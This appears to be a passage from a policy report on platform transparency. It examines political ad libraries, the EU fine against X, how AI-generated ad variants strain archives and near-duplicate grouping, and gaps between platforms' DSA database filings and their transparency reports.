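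A hand search of this kind is impractical for a large archive. If an assistant needs ten seconds per ad, checking the 3.7 million ads in the 2018–19 Facebook study would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If the data included a yes-or-no column for the AI label, a computer could list every labeled ad in minutes, though the list would still miss AI-made ads that nobody had declared or detected.

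Babwah Brennen and colleagues proposed such a column in March 2025. The companies have since given viewers more information through the menu notices of July 2026, but people must open these one ad at a time, so they do not help anyone count the ads that carry them.

The shortage of data affected the wider debate about AI and elections, because small collections cannot show whether AI-made ads were rare or just hard to find. Three other trackers also had fewer than 100 examples each a few months after the 2024 vote. A team at Purdue University had just under 500, including posts by ordinary users going back to 2017.

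### What the libraries made possible

Researchers have used even incomplete libraries to find campaigns that individual viewers could not have recognized. Edelson and colleagues compared the texts of ads from different pages and found 172 groups of pages that ran nearly identical ads without declaring a connection. Many were harmless, such as local branches of the same charity. But in 16 groups, the pages posed as separate communities while spreading the same political content.

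In one of these groups, 23 pages with names such as "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots" each listed itself as the payer for its own ads. Together they spent $163,539, an average of $23 per ad. Someone who saw one ad would have had no reason to suspect a link to the other 22 pages. The researchers found the link because the ads had similar text and were all in one archive.

Meta's library also helped expose a pro-Russian campaign on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. *No Embargo in Sight*, by AI Forensics, documents the campaign. The group, which investigates algorithms, used automated methods to find political ads that Meta had missed and to detect coordination among them.

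Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, worked with the American Sunlight Project to count ads for "nudifiers," AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual images. Meta announced new measures against such ads in June 2025, but the two groups found that it had since run 4,215 more, for 15 services. The ads reached 359,547 users in the EU and the UK, an average of about 85 per ad. After the reporters contacted Meta, it removed hundreds of ads and at least twenty pages and accounts. The action step of the disclosure chain worked as intended here, although one operator had already placed another 330 ads through other pages.

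The payer field was nearly useless in that investigation. Advertisers had entered names such as "ddd," "Potozmgz" and "111," and Meta had published them as the disclosures that EU law requires. The names were more accurate for ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan, so Meta can evidently obtain better information about its advertisers in at least some countries.

### The decision against X

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). The fine included €45 million for the misleading blue checkmarks that X sells, €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and €35 million for its ad library.

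The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes an ad library at X that was very difficult to use. The search form required an advertiser's account name, one EU country and a time period. A reporter could not use it to find out who was advertising against a project such as a runway without already knowing the advertiser's account name. X supplied the results only as a spreadsheet file with a link to each ad instead of the ad itself, so the content was lost if the advertiser deleted the post.

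Each search also took at least 200 seconds, even if the report was empty. Commission staff found that the user's browser checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and X's system released it only after exactly 100 checks. When the staff sent the checks faster, they got reports in 15 seconds without errors.

A three-minute delay is a nuisance for one search, but it prevents most systematic research. Checking 500 advertisers in all 27 EU countries requires 13,500 reports, which would take 750 hours at 200 seconds each. At 15 seconds each, they would take 56 hours.

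Many ads were missing as well. The French researcher Paul Bouchaud had a record of 31,362 ads that X had shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. In a random sample of 250, only 58% were in the library, largely because X did not return ads from suspended or deleted accounts. Those are the accounts a scam investigator would most want to see. CheckFirst had much better results when it searched for ten ads one day after they appeared, which suggests that entries disappeared over time. The Commission saw this happen with one large advertiser in Germany. A report from May 2024 listed more than 260 ads, but a report produced five weeks later for the same period was empty.

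The API did not work either. CheckFirst told X about the fault in November 2023, and the Commission got the same error message in several later trials, even with a $100-a-month subscription. X blamed a bug, which it said it had fixed on July 13, 2024, the day after the Commission issued its preliminary findings.

X also offered a file of posts that users had declared as commercial. The file was 13 gigabytes and had at least 161 million entries, too many for ordinary software to open. But each entry appeared at least 57 times, which X could have noticed by opening the file, so there were fewer than three million distinct entries.

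X objected that the Commission had never explained what "multicriteria queries" meant, that other platforms had read Article 39 similarly, and that its technical architecture limited the speed of searches. It called the French sample very limited and said that advertisers had a right to delete their posts. It also pointed out that its independent auditors had found the library compliant.

The complaint about guidance has some merit because Article 39 does not specify which fields users must be able to search, and the European Commission had not used its power to issue guidelines. But no reasonable reading of the law requires a built-in wait or permits a broken API. The favorable audit is not very reassuring, since the auditors themselves had failed to get the API to work. On deletion, the Commission answered that the one-year rule exists partly to stop dishonest advertisers from hiding their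 ads by removing them.

X is changing the library while contesting the decision. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X has promised better search features, faster responses, more information about each ad and a working API. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for auditing the changes. The Commission accepted the plan on July 16, 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months, until January 2027, to carry it out. An independent audit must follow.

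X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs* (2026) that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. The Commission responded that it is ready to defend the fine in court, according to AFP's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine after U.S. seeks to join* (2026).

TikTok avoided a fine for similar problems. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's library lacked information on what ads contained, whom they targeted and who paid for them, as European Interest reported in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act*. TikTok then offered binding commitments to improve it, and the Commission accepted them on the day it fined X, according to *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025) by BEUC,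 the European consumer organization.

### Volume, design and unwillingness

Most of the failures that auditors have found would remain even if a library held only a hundred ads, which suggests that they come from how companies built their libraries or from how little they checked. X's search form would still require the advertiser's name, and Meta's entries would still omit interests. Google would still provide no number to connect an ad with its entry, and a payer could still be listed as "ddd."

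Volume played a larger part in Facebook's failure to recognize political ads. A small team could classify a hundred ads correctly, but for millions Facebook relied mainly on software, which made mistakes. Still, its much lower error rate in the United States shows that it could do better where it had adapted its system well. Volume also caused the NYU team's hand search to fail, but only because the exported data lacked a column that the companies could have filled from their own labels.

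X was the only company to argue that volume itself was an obstacle, saying that storing the content of every ad would take disproportionate storage and processing power. The Commission replied that X already stored the ads to show them to users. That is a good answer for ads that are still running, but keeping every image and video for another year does require some extra storage.

It is harder to tell poor design from unwillingness. The Commission considered the 200-second wait intentional, and the fixed count of 100 checks makes an accident unlikely. The duplicated file looks more like carelessness, as does a ten-day outage in October 2023 that the Commission traced to a typing error in a download link. The Commission did not have to decide between the two to fine X, and concluded that X had acted intentionally or at least negligently. Meta runs the same kind of ads in Singapore, Taiwan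 and the EU, but its payer names are more accurate in Singapore and Taiwan, which suggests that it does less in the EU by choice.

These audits may understate the effects of volume. Most of them checked a few hundred or a few thousand ads that someone had already seen, so investigators did not have to find those ads among millions of others. All the samples also date from March 2025 or earlier, before most of the growth in spending on AI-made political ads.

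## What thousands of versions of one ad do to an ad library

Ad libraries keep one entry per ad. This works for a traditional ad because the advertiser finishes it before anyone sees it, so one entry describes what every viewer saw. When software makes a new version for each audience, or even each viewer, it is unclear what one entry should describe.

### From a finished ad to an ad for one viewer

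Some AI ad tools let the advertiser choose which versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Meta product that offers rewordings of the advertiser's own text. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) reports that another Meta tool makes versions of a video with different lengths, sound, captions or endings. Political campaigns can clone an approved ad into hundreds of versions for different audiences, according to Sridhar's *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026).

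Each of these versions exists before anyone sees it, so the platform can store it. But someone who reads one entry no longer knows what the campaign told everyone else. The set of versions may also keep changing. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool, initially for selected advertisers, that generates new ads from the results of earlier ones and then tests them.

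Platforms also assemble ads from parts when they display them. An advertiser can give Google up to 15 headlines and four descriptions for a single search ad, according to Search Engine Land's *A guide to ad variations in Google Ads*. If each ad shows three headlines and one or two descriptions, and order counts, there are 15 × 14 × 13 × (4 + 4 × 3) = 43,680 possible ads. Repli's *Why Don't I See All of My Ad Variations?* gives the same total. Google's software chooses among them based on the ad format, the type of query, the context and past results for similar combinations, according to PPC Land's *Inside Google's search ad design engine*.

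Meta's *Asset Feed Spec* describes a similar system, in which Meta either picks the combinations itself or follows the advertiser's rules. One Meta format accepts ten images or videos, five texts, five headlines and five descriptions, according to Swipe Insight's *What to Know as Meta Replaces Dynamic Creative with Flexible Ad Format* (2024). These make 1,250 possible combinations. An older Meta tool of this kind did not work with political ads, according to Connectio's *About Dynamic Creative*, so assembled ads may be more common in commerce than in politics.

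With assembled ads, the advertiser may never see the exact ad a given viewer sees. A combination can also mislead even if each part is defensible. Suppose one headline in the runway campaign reads "The city's own study" and one description reads "Homes here could lose a third of their value." If the city studied only noise and the price estimate comes from a consultant, the combined ad falsely implies that the estimate is the city's.

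Software could go further and write an ad, or set a price, for one person. Angus, Hayden and Carah (2026), in *Online ads are becoming harder to spot*, describe Google's plans for ads inside chatbot conversations and for discounts that only one person sees. They warn that outsiders cannot audit offers that nobody else receives. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) contrasts the industry's caution with research proposals for building ads into AI-written answers, including auctions in which advertisers bid on the answer piece by piece as the software generates it. Under such a system, the answer itself might favor a product, leaving no separate ad to archive.

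| How the ad is made | What exists before anyone sees it | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic variants | Every version | In use |
| Assembly at display | The parts and any rules for combining them | In use |
| An ad written for one viewer | Instructions, and data about the viewer | Google has outlined plans, and researchers have proposed designs |

Meta reportedly aims to let brands create and target entire ads with AI by the end of 2026, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta expands Advantage+ with Gen AI ad creativity tools for advertisers*. An advertiser could automate its ads this way and still show the same ad to thousands of people.

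### How much a team can read

Suppose a team of five reads 20,000 ads a month, spending about two and a half minutes on each ad. If 1,000 advertisers run 20 variants each, the team can read every ad. Twenty variants is a realistic number for a political advertiser before generative AI. The collection of Google political ads in *Analyzing Online Political Advertisements* (2021) had 15,116 ads from 665 sponsors, or about 23 each, excluding duplicates and non-English ads.

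If the same 1,000 advertisers run 2,000 variants each, the library gains two million ads a month, and the team reads 1% of them. Reading all of one month's ads would take the team more than eight years. Even one operator can use up months of the team's time. *‘Dark ads’ challenge truth and our democracy* (Angus and Andrejevic, 2025) mentions a network of accounts that ran about 100,000 misleading ads, which the team would need five months to read.

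The team's chance of finding a false claim depends on how many of an advertiser's variants contain it. If the team picks ads at random, it has a 1% chance of reading a claim that appears in only one variant. If the claim appears in 100 of the advertiser's 2,000 variants, the chance of reading it at least once is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If it appears in all 2,000, the team will almost certainly see it. Volume therefore mainly hides claims that appear in only a few variants. A random sample can still estimate how common such claims are, but it will not find most of them.

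### Reading one ad from each group

The obvious remedy is to group near-duplicates and read one example from each group. A common measure of how similar two texts are is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different elements they share, such as words or short strings of characters, divided by the number of different elements in both together. Two texts count as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

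Comparing each of two million ads with every other takes about two trillion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them. It uses a function to turn every string in a text into a scrambled number, and keeps the smallest. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with 100 different functions gives each text a fingerprint of 100 numbers that is quick to compare. *LSH methods for data deduplication in a Wikipedia artificial dataset* (2021) explains how software then sorts texts with matching fingerprints into buckets and compares only those in the same bucket. The work then grows in proportion to the number of texts instead of its square.

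Software can fingerprint images too, usually by their pattern of light and dark, which barely changes when someone resizes a picture. To match ads that share a message but not its wording or picture, software can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar content. Unlike a fingerprint of the wording, an embedding can match a text with its translation.

The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose the airport plans 20 night flights a week, and the original ad reads: "The new runway will bring 20 night flights a week over our homes. Vote no on Sunday." Here are two variants, compared with it word by word.

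| Variant | Words shared with the original | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Vote no on Sunday. The new runway means 20 flights a week over our homes at night." (true) | 15 of 19 | 79% |
| "The new runway will bring 200 night flights a week over our homes. Vote no on Sunday." (false) | 16 of 18 | 89% |

A similarity threshold of 75% groups the honest rewording and the false variant with the original, so a reader who opens one example will probably miss the false number. At 85%, the honest rewording gets its own group, but the false variant stays with the original. At 95%, the reader sees all three separately, but grouping has saved no work. No threshold separates only the false variant, because it changes less of the text than the honest rewording does. Embeddings probably have the same weakness, since both variants are about night flights over homes.

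The reading team faces this problem on a larger scale. Suppose a loose threshold sorts each advertiser's 2,000 variants into 20 groups of 100. The team can read one example from each of the 20,000 groups every month. It will certainly find a false claim that appears in every variant in a group, up from a 63% chance without grouping. But if only one of the 100 variants contains the claim, the chance that the team picks it is still 1%. A tight threshold that left 1,000 groups per advertiser would produce a million examples, and the team could read 2% of them.

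A better tool would also list what differs within each group, such as numbers, names and the word "not". A reader who saw that one variant had "200" where the others had "20" could check it in seconds. This is harder to do for video, where the important difference might be a face or a tone of voice.

In real archives, the savings vary widely. Pai (2026), in *Google Ads Transparency Center*, examined Google's library in September 2026 for a company that sells design software. The first 12 German image ads from the software firm monday.com were four designs in three sizes each, so grouping would cut the reading by two thirds. Pai also found about 20,000 entries for the owner of Grammarly, a writing tool. Those entries alone would occupy the team for a month.

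A much larger test used public comments on proposed US regulations, which campaign organizations often submit as form letters. *DOCKET* (2026) used MinHash to sort 10.79 million comments into 7.94 million groups, so reading one comment per group would save only 26% of the reading. Of those groups, 98.7% held a single comment. However, 424 large groups held 20.3% of all comments, and reading one comment from each would cover a fifth of the archive. Ad variants should group better than comments by unconnected people, because they start from one brief. But a language model can reword every copy at almost no cost, and a method that compares wording will then find fewer matches.

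Grouping can also expose a sponsor. Edelson and colleagues used similar texts to connect the 23 Facebook pages that posed as separate communities. An advertiser who has AI rewrite each page's ads would make such pages harder to connect.

### Search, rate limits and downloads

Varied wording makes it harder for a keyword search to find every version of an ad, but easier to find the advertiser. Suppose 60% of the airport's variants contain the word "runway" and the rest mention only "airport expansion" or "night flights". A reporter who searches for "runway" misses 40% of the variants. But an advertiser with 2,000 variants will almost certainly use the obvious word in some of them, so the reporter is more likely to find the advertiser than if the advertiser had run a single ad. The reporter can then request everything from that advertiser's page.

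Meta's Ad Library API accepts requests for up to ten pages at a time. Its keyword search covers text, images and the sound in videos, but it treats each space as "and", has no "or" operator, and does not translate. Someone looking for five phrasings in four languages must run 20 searches and merge the results.

Search is also less dependable than the documentation suggests. The Austrian research institute ÖIAT tested four libraries for *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026). On Meta, searching for a phrase copied from an ad did not reliably return that ad, and on TikTok, obvious search terms often failed to return relevant ads. Google still had no search by content, and neither did Snapchat.

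Meta's API returns an error if someone sends too many requests. Suppose the limit lets a researcher collect 20,000 entries an hour. Collecting a month's ads would then take one hour in the smaller example and 100 hours, or about four days, in the larger one. Four days is tolerable for a single copy, but researchers who want to catch deletions have to copy the archive repeatedly, and they could no longer do that daily in the larger example.

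Images and videos take even longer to download. Meta's *Archived Ad* states that users can download the material for only one archived ad at a time. At ten seconds per ad, downloading 20,000 ads takes 56 hours and two million takes more than 5,500.

Google's website has no export function, according to NetLab UFRJ's *YouTube*, but researchers can query its data on EU ads through BigQuery, Google's database service. That should work better for large archives, but when Mozilla and CheckFirst tested it in early 2024, the data held a link to each ad instead of the ad's content, so a researcher who wanted to group two million ads by their wording would first have to open two million pages.

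### How libraries display versions today

Meta can put several versions of an ad under one library number. The entry lists the different texts, titles, captions and link descriptions, but Meta's documentation includes no field for which ones appeared together or how many people saw each. The reach figure covers the whole ad. If the runway ad has five texts and reached 60,000 people, a reporter cannot tell whether the false text reached 50 of them or 50,000.

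Pai reports that Google's library shows at most five variations of an ad. Most of the 43,680 possible combinations probably never run, but someone who sees five in the library cannot tell whether viewers saw six or 6,000. Google has more detailed data, since its *About the combinations report for responsive search ads* tells advertisers where to look up the combinations in their own ads. Advertisers get more data than the public, though Search Engine Land complains that even theirs is limited.

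Separate entries can also make a particular ad hard to identify. Mozilla and CheckFirst found several identical ads for the same app in Apple's library and could not always tell which one they had seen. On Booking.com they had trouble matching every ad they tested, and on Zalando they could not match any with certainty.

Reach figures also become less useful when a campaign has many small entries. Google promises in *Ads transparency* to show the total number of recipients for each ad in some regions, but ÖIAT found only broad ranges on Google and TikTok, such as 0 to 1,000. If a campaign has 2,000 entries, each in that range, its total could be anywhere from a few thousand to almost two million. Pai found that Google also waits 90 days before publishing how often an ad appeared, and the runway vote would be over by then.

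### A record for a whole campaign

A library could instead keep one record for the campaign and list the versions inside it. A record for the runway ads might look like this.

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Stable campaign identifier | One number attached to all 400 ads |
| Brief or template | "Stress noise to parents and house prices to owners over fifty," plus the parts supplied |
| Range of outputs | Every text, image and video that ran, with the differences marked |
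| Reach per version | The text with "200 night flights" reached 9,000 people |
| Audience per version | That text went to homeowners over fifty |

CheckFirst's proposed standard format gives each campaign an identifier and lists every piece of creative content with its own identifier. But it breaks reach down only by country, region and demographic group, not by individual version. Adding reach for each version would let a reporter start with the most widely seen versions, or look for odd ones aimed at a small group.

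Campaigns may tell different groups different things, so it matters which version of an ad went to which audience. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) gives the example of an advertiser with two ads, one for people interested in NPR, the American public radio network, and one for people interested in the reality show *Duck Dynasty*. Facebook's library might report both audiences without showing which ad each one was sent.

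Storage needs don't justify leaving assembled ads out of an ad library. The library can save the 15 headlines and four descriptions once, then record each combination as a short row of numbers with a count of how often it appeared. Even if all 43,680 combinations ran, the list would take up less than a megabyte. Generated images and videos need far more space because each one is a separate file.

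The brief may be the most informative line in the record, but it cannot replace the outputs. An advertiser could ask for "a persuasive ad about aircraft noise" and get an ad with a false number that was not in the brief. Advertisers would object, with some reason, that publishing the brief reveals their strategy to competitors. Platforms could give the brief only to regulators and publish the versions, which viewers have already seen, along with their reach.

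Platforms also have to keep an ad's campaign identifier after removing the ad. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that Article 39 exempts the content, sponsor and payer of removed ads from disclosure. Readers may therefore be unable to use wording to group the worst variant in a campaign with the others. If the platform kept the identifier, they could at least see which campaign the removed ad belonged to.

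Sponsors could still split a campaign across accounts so that each part gets a different identifier. The library could counter this by adding a second identifier based on similarity, as *DOCKET* does for groups of comments. Researchers would not have to repeat the grouping, and unconnected pages with matching ads would be easier to spot. The second identifier would have all the problems of choosing a similarity threshold, so it should supplement the first.

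### When the audience is one person

The DSA bars ad libraries from containing personal data about people who saw an ad or could have seen it. For a mass-market ad, a platform can comply by publishing only totals. But if software writes an ad for one person, the ad's content may be personal data. Angus and colleagues imagine someone who tells an AI assistant about feeling stressed and then sees an ad offering a discount on a case of wine. The text of that ad could reveal the conversation. Even if the text were harmless, Meta's current format would be a problem. It breaks down reach by age, gender and country, so the entry for an ad with one viewer would describe that person.

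Leaving ads with personal details out of the library would protect viewers, but it would let advertisers avoid the library by making every ad unique. Platforms could instead replace the personal details with placeholders. "Anna, planes will pass 300 meters above your house on Mill Lane" would become "[Name], planes will pass [distance] above your house on [street]." Readers could still see the claim and check it against the flight plans. This works when software fills gaps in a template, but less well when a model writes the whole ad around someone's circumstances, which may identify them even without a name or address.

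A minimum audience would be simpler to apply. For example, a platform could publish only versions that at least 50 people saw. But if the runway campaign reached 60,000 people with 6,000 versions, each seen by ten people, this rule would hide every version. The platform would need to publish at least the number of hidden versions and their combined reach, so that people using the library could tell an advertiser with 6,000 hidden ads from one with none.

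The best arrangement is probably to publish the template, the totals and every version that identifies nobody, and to let regulators and approved researchers inspect the rest under confidentiality rules. The regulators and researchers could also check whether the published template matches what people actually saw. Without that check, a sponsor could publish a harmless template and put false claims in the personalized text.

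## A public record of every moderation decision

The EU's DSA Transparency Database collects platforms' statements of reasons for their moderation decisions and lets anyone search or download them. It is already as large as an ad library might become if every advertiser ran thousands of variants. The European Commission counted 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms in the 180 days up to early September 2026. Collecting and storing that many records has proved manageable, but learning from them is harder because many are vague and outsiders cannot compare any of them with the content they describe.

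### One removed post

Suppose a resident shares the AI-generated video of a jet skimming a roof, and the platform removes it under its rule against misleading synthetic media. The platform sends the resident a notice that explains the decision and how to appeal. Its software sends the European Commission a copy of the notice without the resident's personal data or the appeal options. The Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what the copy must contain.

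| Field | Entry for the removed video | Required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction | Removal of content | Yes |
| Ground | Breach of the platform's terms (the alternative is illegal content) | Yes |
| Rule and explanation | The synthetic media rule, and how the video broke it | Yes |
| Facts and circumstances | Up to 5,000 characters of free text | Yes |
| Category | Negative effects on civic discourse or elections | Yes |
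| Keyword | Misinformation | No |
| Type of content | Video, synthetic media | Yes |
| Language | Blank | No |
| Where the restriction applies | All EU countries | Yes |
| Dates | Posted May 4, removed May 6 | Yes |
| Source | The platform's own initiative (the alternatives are various kinds of notice) | Yes |
| Automation | Software detected the video, and a person made the decision | Yes |
| Reference number | The platform's own number for this statement | Yes |

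The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database does not contain the content itself. The database also has no field for a post's web address. The only content identifier it accepts is a product barcode, which could identify a banned product but not the resident's video. A reader could learn that a platform removed an AI-made video on May 6, but could not watch it and judge whether the removal was fair. A regulator could probably use the reference number to request the video from the platform.

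The database excludes decisions about spam and, as Papaevangelou and Votta point out, decisions to remove content on the orders of a court or other public authority.

### Twenty-one million statements a day

The September total averages about 21 million statements a day, or 245 a second. The team of five that reads 20,000 ads a month would need almost 16,000 years to read six months of statements.

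Computers handle this volume without much trouble. Platforms can send 100 statements in one request, so the day's filings fit into about 211,000 requests. The daily download files range from 5 megabytes to 5 gigabytes, according to the European Commission's *Explore Data Overview*. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* puts the full history at about four terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The Commission also publishes free software and monthly summaries of about seven megabytes each. Maynard used the summaries to build a public dashboard with only two megabytes of data.

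Access to individual statements is more limited. The search page covers the last six months, and users can view only the first 10,000 results of a search and export only the first 1,000. Researchers who need more must download the daily files. The European Commission lists those files as available for 18 months in its FAQ but for five years in its overview. Someone studying the runway vote three years later might therefore find every statement or only totals, depending on which figure is correct.

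Most of the statements don't concern social media. In *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, Maynard found that Google Shopping files the large majority, hundreds of millions a month, almost entirely for product listings it removed as outside the scope of its marketplace. TikTok, Facebook, Pinterest, Amazon and AliExpress account for most of the rest. The 60 largest filers produce about 99.97% of all statements. At that rate, the other 307 platforms in the September count would have filed just over a million in total.

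Database totals therefore depend heavily on one shopping service. In late June 2026 the Commission's search page showed a six-month total of 2.42 billion, so the total rose 57% in about ten weeks. If the two pages count statements the same way, platforms must have filed more than twice as many per day over the summer as in the first half of the year. A change in how Google Shopping handles listings could explain the increase, which is not evidence that people posted more harmful content.

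The Commission's front page lists the share of fully automated decisions as 43%, but the share varies widely between platforms. In the second half of 2025, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, and Facebook marked none.

The most common reason for a restriction is a catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which the Commission called "Scope of platform service" until July 2025. The second and third most common are prohibited products and breaches of consumer information rules. The July 2025 update also dropped the category for pornography and sexualized content, leaving an optional keyword for adult sexual material, so anyone who tracks such removals over time now has to rely on platforms to fill it in.

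### The first months

Researchers began to analyze the database within weeks of its launch in September 2023. Kaushal and colleagues, whose study Papaevangelou and Votta summarize, combined a legal analysis with an examination of 131 million statements from 15 platforms in November 2023. They found that platforms justified most decisions by citing their own terms and seldom cited national or EU law. Platforms also gave almost no information about the language of the content, which the DSA does not require them to report. Without this information, researchers cannot tell whether a platform moderates Danish or Maltese posts less carefully than English ones.

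*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) covered 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. It also compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports. X had filed 466,000 statements but reported more than two million moderation actions for the same period.

Another early study, by Drolsbach and Pröllochs, found that TikTok filed over 350 times as many statements per user as X. A large part of the difference arose because X had chosen to leave most of its decisions out of the database, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more strictly TikTok moderates.

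### An election that barely shows

A major election should be a good test of whether the database shows how platforms moderate content. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Transparency Falls Short*, using the European Parliament elections of June 6–9, 2024. They downloaded the statements that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube had filed for March through October of that year. The paper gives the total as 1.58 billion, although its figures for the individual platforms add up to 1.33 billion.

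For each platform, Tessa and colleagues tracked the daily number of statements and the average time between a post's publication and the decision to restrict it. They compared the months before the vote, the weeks between the vote and the election of the Commission President on July 18, and the months that followed. Six of the eight platforms showed a somewhat stronger upward trend in statements in the middle period, but the changes were small. They checked whether platforms had caught up later by removing election-period posts in the autumn, and found no sign of it.

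The researchers then examined eight of the sharpest spikes, and only one had a clear connection to the elections. On September 11, LinkedIn restricted an unusual number of comments posted about 45 days earlier. The researchers could recognize these as election misinformation because LinkedIn had filed them under the specific category for civic discourse and elections. Facebook had a spike on September 29, but its statements cited only a broad section of Meta's terms on what people may share and do, so they could have concerned almost anything.

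The platforms had told the Commission in their risk assessments that they took special measures for the elections, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. Perhaps the measures changed little, or prevented problems in ways that do not generate statements. The statements may also have been too vague to reveal a real change. TikTok filed about 2.6 million statements a day during the study. If it had increased its removals of false election claims from 5,000 to 15,000 a day, its total would have risen by only 0.4%. Unless TikTok put those removals in the elections category, nobody could have noticed.

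Platforms did not become much more specific over time. On average, the eight put 42.68% of their statements in the catch-all category during the database's first 100 days and 41.04% during the last 100 days of the study, almost a year later. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. All eight filled in every field that is always required, but TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field blank.

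TikTok filed 12,010 statements with an impossible sequence of dates, in which the decision came before the post. Nearly all were filed on one day in May. They made up only about 0.1% of that day's filings, but they could make up much of a sample limited to the fastest decisions. The Commission's system could easily catch these errors. Its documentation requires a restriction to end no earlier than it began, but lists no similar rule for the date of the post.

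### Two accounts of the same decisions

The largest platforms must publish transparency reports with half-yearly totals, and since July 2025 they have had to use a standard template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first of these standardized reports with the database, using all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025.

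Both sources should give about the same number of decisions. The table covers restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These make up the great majority of what most platforms report.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the report | Database as a share of report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 107% |
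| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 102% |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 95% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 91% |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 4% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 3% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 0.6% |
| X | None | 20.87 million | 0% |

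The exception for spam may explain part of the gap, because a platform could count a removed spam comment in its report without having to file a statement. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap. X files statements only for illegal content, so the database has no record of the 20.87 million decisions that X says it made under its own terms.

The database and the companies' reports also differ on decisions prompted by outside notices. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 statements for notices of illegal content but counted 2,961 such actions in its report. It may have filed ordinary user complaints under the legal heading. YouTube reported 84 actions prompted by trusted flaggers, organizations that national regulators have recognized as experts on illegal content, but the database contains one.

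Platforms often filed statements late, though the DSA requires them to file "without undue delay". X filed nothing on 52 of the 184 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days, so a reporter who checked the database the day before the runway vote would miss most of its recent decisions. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in October and then caught up. LinkedIn and Snapchat filed every day with almost no delay, yet they are among the platforms with the largest gaps in the table, so regular filing is weak evidence that a platform's records are complete.

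The entries on automation are also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, but their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated, with the content found by a person, but its report describes very high levels of full automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual and made them on the day the content appeared. Almost all of X's statements concerned synthetic media, which people would struggle to identify that quickly in large numbers.

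Synthetic media is also the only content type that could show how much AI-made content platforms remove. TikTok used nearly every other type in its statements, but never this one. A count of "synthetic media" statements across the eight platforms would consist mainly of X's. Trujillo and colleagues support a separate field for AI-generated content, but it would help only if platforms filled it in.

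The reports also contain errors. YouTube reported the recall of its moderation software as 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for ads, figures so far apart that they probably measure different things. X reported more moderators who speak English than moderators in total.

The number of statements is also a poor guide to how much content platforms host. Even by the lower of the two 2024 totals, the eight platforms filed about 5.4 million statements a day around the elections. In late 2025 they filed 3.4 million a day, a drop of more than a third, while AI-made content online was growing.

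The gap between a platform's own reports and the database can change direction from one report to the next. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and De Bruijn (2025) compared the account terminations Instagram reported with those in the database. In its third report under the DSA, Instagram reported 18 million terminations, while the database had 12.6 million. In the fourth, it reported 18.5 million, while the database had 23.7 million. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Instagram's independent auditor noted that the company had no fully standardized process for reconciling the two.

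### What the contradictions are worth

Papaevangelou and Votta defend the database partly because it lets outsiders find problems like these. Earlier laws in Germany and Austria required platforms to publish half-yearly totals, but outsiders had little to check them against. Platforms must now also submit millions of separate entries to the database, which anyone with a computer can compare with the platforms' own reports. X's claim to moderate everything by hand would have been much harder to challenge without the database.

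Researchers can also use the database to study platforms' general practices. Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million statements from its first four months and found that the eight platforms applied 99% of their decisions across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Decisions limited to particular countries took longer and more often followed a report from a person. TikTok's median delay for such decisions in France was over 30 days. These results rely on the platforms' own entries, but platforms have little obvious reason to misstate where a restriction applies.

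This defense is convincing but limited. A contradiction between the two records is good evidence that at least one is wrong or that they count different things. It does not show which record is right, and comparing them cannot expose a decision that a platform left out of both. A company could also make its totals agree without making its explanations more truthful. Kaushal and colleagues warned that platforms may use the database mainly to display compliance.

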